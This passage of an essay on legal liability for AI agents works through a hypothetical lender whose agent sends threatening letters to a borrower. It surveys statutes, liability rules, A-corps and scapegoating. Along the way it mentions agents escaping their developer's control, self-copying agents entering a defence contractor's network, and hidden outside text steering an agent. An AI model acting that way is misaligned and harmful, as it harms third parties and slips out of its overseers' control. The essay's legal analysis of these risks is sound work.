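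A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Traditional liability rules often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that courts may struggle to apply these rules to systems that behave unpredictably.

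AB 316 removes the autonomy defence but does not create a new kind of claim. The borrower would still have to prove, for instance, that the lender was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss. The lender could still argue that the threats were unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, thinks the autonomy defence was already doubtful, so the statute may change few results.

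The statute also does not settle how to divide liability along a chain. Srinivasan (2026) points out that several developers' agents may work together without any human authorising the combination. One of its suggestions is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. This would give the borrower an obvious defendant, but in the debt case that defendant would be the company that built the model, even though the lender chose the target and decided not to read the letters.

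### How much the law needs to change for developers

Lawyers disagree about whether existing law can deal with AI agents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) concludes that AI largely fits traditional legal principles. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) disagrees and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, Just Security, 2 December 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

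The main difficulty in holding developers liable is what a claimant must prove. Under strict liability, a claimant need not show that the defendant was careless. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is.

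The EU has chosen strict liability for defective AI products that companies release from 9 December 2026. This may help someone injured by a faulty agent, but the borrower would have a weaker claim. The new rules cover psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and they do not cover purely financial loss. She would also have to prove that the product was defective, and the developer could reply that a model that writes forceful letters on request is working as intended.

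In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would divide cases by how the user and the agent worked together. If the agent served purely as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings would apply. The other categories are joint planning by the user and the agent, and "autonomous drift". The debt case looks like drift if the manager's goal was neutral, since nobody chose the threats and the developer did not specifically foresee them.

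### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose sorting AI systems by the danger they pose and by whether anyone can answer for them. Their scheme, described in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), is based on medieval English animal law.

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An owner can answer for it | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | "Pit bull", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients. The owner is liable and faces closer regulation |
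| Nobody clearly can | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of people have modified. Society largely tolerates it | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create more agents. Existing law may not reach anyone |

The lender's system has an owner, so the scheme would class it as a Pomeranian (low risk) or a pit bull (high risk), depending on how serious one considers threats to people in debt. The borrower cannot see the owner, so to her the agent called Daniel Marsh looks like a fox, which has no owner. The scheme works only after somebody has traced the agent to its owner.

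Farrar presents the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but it could identify them as its own. They were closer to a pit bull that had got over the fence, and an escaped dog still belongs to its owner. If a company stopped owning an agent just by losing control of it, the most careless companies would benefit most.

### Firebreaks in a long chain

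Tomašev and colleagues start from the rule that whoever accepts a task is responsible for all of it, including any parts they delegate. If A hires B and B hires C, A claims from B for C's mistakes, and B then claims from C. This rule fails in a long chain because a user at the top cannot be expected to audit an agent several steps below.

They suggest "liability firebreaks", contractual stopping points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to an outsider.

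Suppose the lender hires a supplier whose orchestrator is about to use a third company's letter-writing agent. At the firebreak, the supplier could accept liability for anything that agent writes. If the supplier did not want the risk, its orchestrator would have to ask the lender's manager before using the agent.

Software cannot pay, so "taking on liability" must mean that the company running the agent has agreed in advance to pay. In the original debt case, all five agents belong to the lender, so the lender would pay even with a firebreak between them. Asking for fresh authority could still help there, because the manager would have a chance to see the letters.

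Tomašev and colleagues also warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them without proper checks. A manager who clicked "approve" 200 times in a day would prevent very little but would leave a record of consenting to every request.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) adds that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the agents below it. A contract could fix this by letting the supplier recover its losses from the company that wrote the bad letters. The borrower would still not be a party to any of these contracts. English law allows a contract to give rights to outsiders, but the supplier would have little reason to agree to that.

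### A company for agents to run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes placing AI agents inside a legal entity with its own assets. It opens with an imaginary household whose AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents in the group has used a defence contractor's network. The law would have to decide whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or 18.

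The lender's four workers raise the same difficulty. If they count as one agent because they share a model, a penalty for the threats also falls on the three that wrote polite reminders. But if they count as four, the one that wrote the threats can't be penalized, because it finished its task and ceased to exist before anybody complained.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another by finding a stable unit with consistent goals that the law can reward or punish. They think human liability alone will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision.

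One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The human owner would give a digital certificate to a manager agent, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate, so a court could ignore how many copies of an agent took part. The owner would have to be an identifiable human, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

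Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to respond to penalties, although Kolt doubts that fines can influence agents that do not value money. They reply that any agent with a goal needs resources to pursue it, especially computing power, so an agent that loses its A-corp's money can do less to pursue its goal. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of money and disappear.

This argument is plausible for a manager agent that runs for years, but not for a worker agent that finishes in ten minutes. It also relies on bad A-corps being eliminated when they fail, and outsiders would bear the losses in the meantime. A victim needs to know how much money each A-corp must keep. One with £500 could send 1,000 threatening letters and then go bankrupt, much as Michael Holland's companies collapsed owing tax. Compulsory insurance or a minimum deposit would help more than legal personality alone.

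Shruti Rajagopalan objects to proposals for legal personhood in general. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan notes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two millennia, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but that they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would keep a human owner but let software do the officeholders' work, so a court would have nobody to ask why the letters went out.

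### The named owner as scapegoat

Many proposals for AI agents would make a named person accountable. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes recommendations from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that include "Name a human accountable for every decision". The danger is that a company will name an employee who cannot control the system and let that person take the blame.

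In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes much of the blame when a larger system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to the pilots of Air France flight 447 and the operators at Chernobyl. It also cites a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

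These disasters were selected, so they cannot show how often scapegoating happens. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) offers evidence from ordinary work, based on interviews with 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems. Five worked in finance, where software approved or refused loans and the workers had to tell the customers. One said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another had seen two friends in very similar situations receive opposite answers and could only apologise.

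Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the software makes the decision and the worker answers for it. Their sample is small, and the bankers answered to annoyed customers, not to courts. But the lender's call handler would be in a similar position if borrowers rang to complain about Daniel Marsh.

Experiments suggest that outsiders also look for a human to blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), people judging a human and an AI that shared responsibility put more of it on the human, even when that meant blaming themselves.

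*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide blame when the AI cannot take a share. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company deploying it. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division.

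One participant's answers in a case about a leaked manuscript show what could happen:

| Party | First answer | If the company took the AI's share | Second answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Company deploying the AI | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – |

The company's share of the fault fell, even though the fault assigned to its own AI had to be reassigned. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. Much of this was arithmetic, since everyone's percentage rises if people scale up the remaining shares to reach 100%. After allowing for that, the figure was 27%.

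That is still a substantial minority, and it includes cases in which participants put the blame on the victim. They answered online and did not deliberate as a jury would. English civil claims of this kind normally go to a judge, who may be less prone to the error but still has to divide the fault somehow.

A named owner resembles a nominee director because both may lend their name to decisions that others make. The strict treatment of nominees in *Conticorp* was justified for Taylor because, as the fund's sole director, he had the legal power to refuse the deals and gave it away. It would be unfair to an employee whose name is on a form, who may never have had such power.

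Naming an owner is still useful if that person has power over the agents. The lender's named owner should be able to stop the agents without asking permission and read their instructions and letters, and should have enough time to do both. UK financial regulation already works roughly like this for senior managers. The regulator can act against the person responsible for part of a firm if it shows that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that part.

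Legislators can also move liability away from the nearest human. The think tank interface cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous.

### Three rules applied to the letters

Suppose that this time an outside supplier ran the four workers for the lender, and the fourth worker wrote three threatening letters to one borrower, who took out an expensive loan to pay. The supplier has since gone bankrupt. A court puts the borrower's loss at £3,000 and considers the lender 60% at fault for having nobody read the letters, the supplier 30% for poor testing, and the developer 10% for a model that produced threats too readily.

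Some American states use an own-share rule, under which each company pays only its percentage of the damages. An employer rule would make the lender liable for its agents as it is for its staff. Joint and several liability lets the borrower claim the full amount from any company at fault.

| | Own share | Employer rule | Joint and several liability |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What she must prove | Carelessness by each company she wants money from | That the agents were doing the lender's work and that the letters would be unlawful if an employee had written them | Carelessness by at least one company that can pay |
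| What she receives | £2,100 (£1,800 from the lender and £300 from the developer) | £3,000 from the lender | £3,000 from the lender or the developer |
| If the lender is also bankrupt | £300 | Nothing, unless the lender had insurance | £3,000 from the developer |
| Who has most reason to prevent the harm | Each company, for its own part | The lender | Whichever company expects to be able to pay |

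The own-share rule seems fair to the companies but is hard on the borrower. She would need evidence of how the developer trained its model in order to collect £300, which would not pay for an expert witness.

The employer rule fits the facts best. The lender chose the target and the supplier, and could have paid someone a little to read a sample of the letters. The borrower would not need to show which agent the threats started with, so an incomplete audit trail would weaken her claim less. If hidden text from an outsider had caused the threats, she could still claim from the lender, which would be better able than she is to look for the outsider.

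English courts have not yet treated software as an employee, so legislators would probably have to create this rule. Gabison and Xian explain that an employer is automatically liable for employees but usually not for independent contractors, so legislators would also have to stop the lender from avoiding liability through its choice of supplier.

Joint and several liability protects the borrower best if one of the liable parties goes bankrupt, and it is already the usual English rule when several parties cause the same damage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest it for people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. In their experiment, jurors who learned the financial consequences of their findings rarely changed them enough to alter who paid. But a developer 10% at fault could end up paying everything, and developers might refuse to sell to small lenders to avoid that risk. Witney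 has a similar worry about investors withdrawing from struggling companies.

A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. The lender could be liable under the employer rule and have to carry insurance, but could recover from a careless supplier or developer. The borrower would then need to win only one claim, and the companies, which hold the records, could dispute their shares of the liability among themselves. The manager would be personally liable only if he had ordered the threats or knowingly let them continue.

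### Why bans and bad reputations do not deter software

Company law can disqualify directors as well as impose financial penalties. Disqualification works because a banned director keeps the same identity, is named on a public register and has a career to lose. The ban may also lead others who see it to behave better.

It is unclear what a court would ban in the debt case. The fourth worker no longer exists. Banning the model would affect the three polite workers and all the developer's other customers. Banning the lender's set-up would achieve little, because the lender could create a new one by changing a few words in the system prompt. Withdrawing a dangerous model can still prevent further harm, as recalling cars with faulty brakes does, but it does not make any other model more careful.

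Reputation depends just as much on a lasting identity. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents a permanent record of verified work, so that others could avoid unreliable ones. They also list an attack in which one operator creates many identities that appear unrelated. An agent with a bad record could easily reappear under a new name.

Their proposal also requires agents to put down a deposit before starting a task and lose it if the work fails. This should work better than a reputation score, because whoever supplied the money loses it even if the agent has disappeared. Bans can also work against the people and companies behind the agents. A regulator can withdraw the lender's permission to collect consumer debts, and if the lender becomes insolvent, a court can disqualify the directors who let the letters go out unread.
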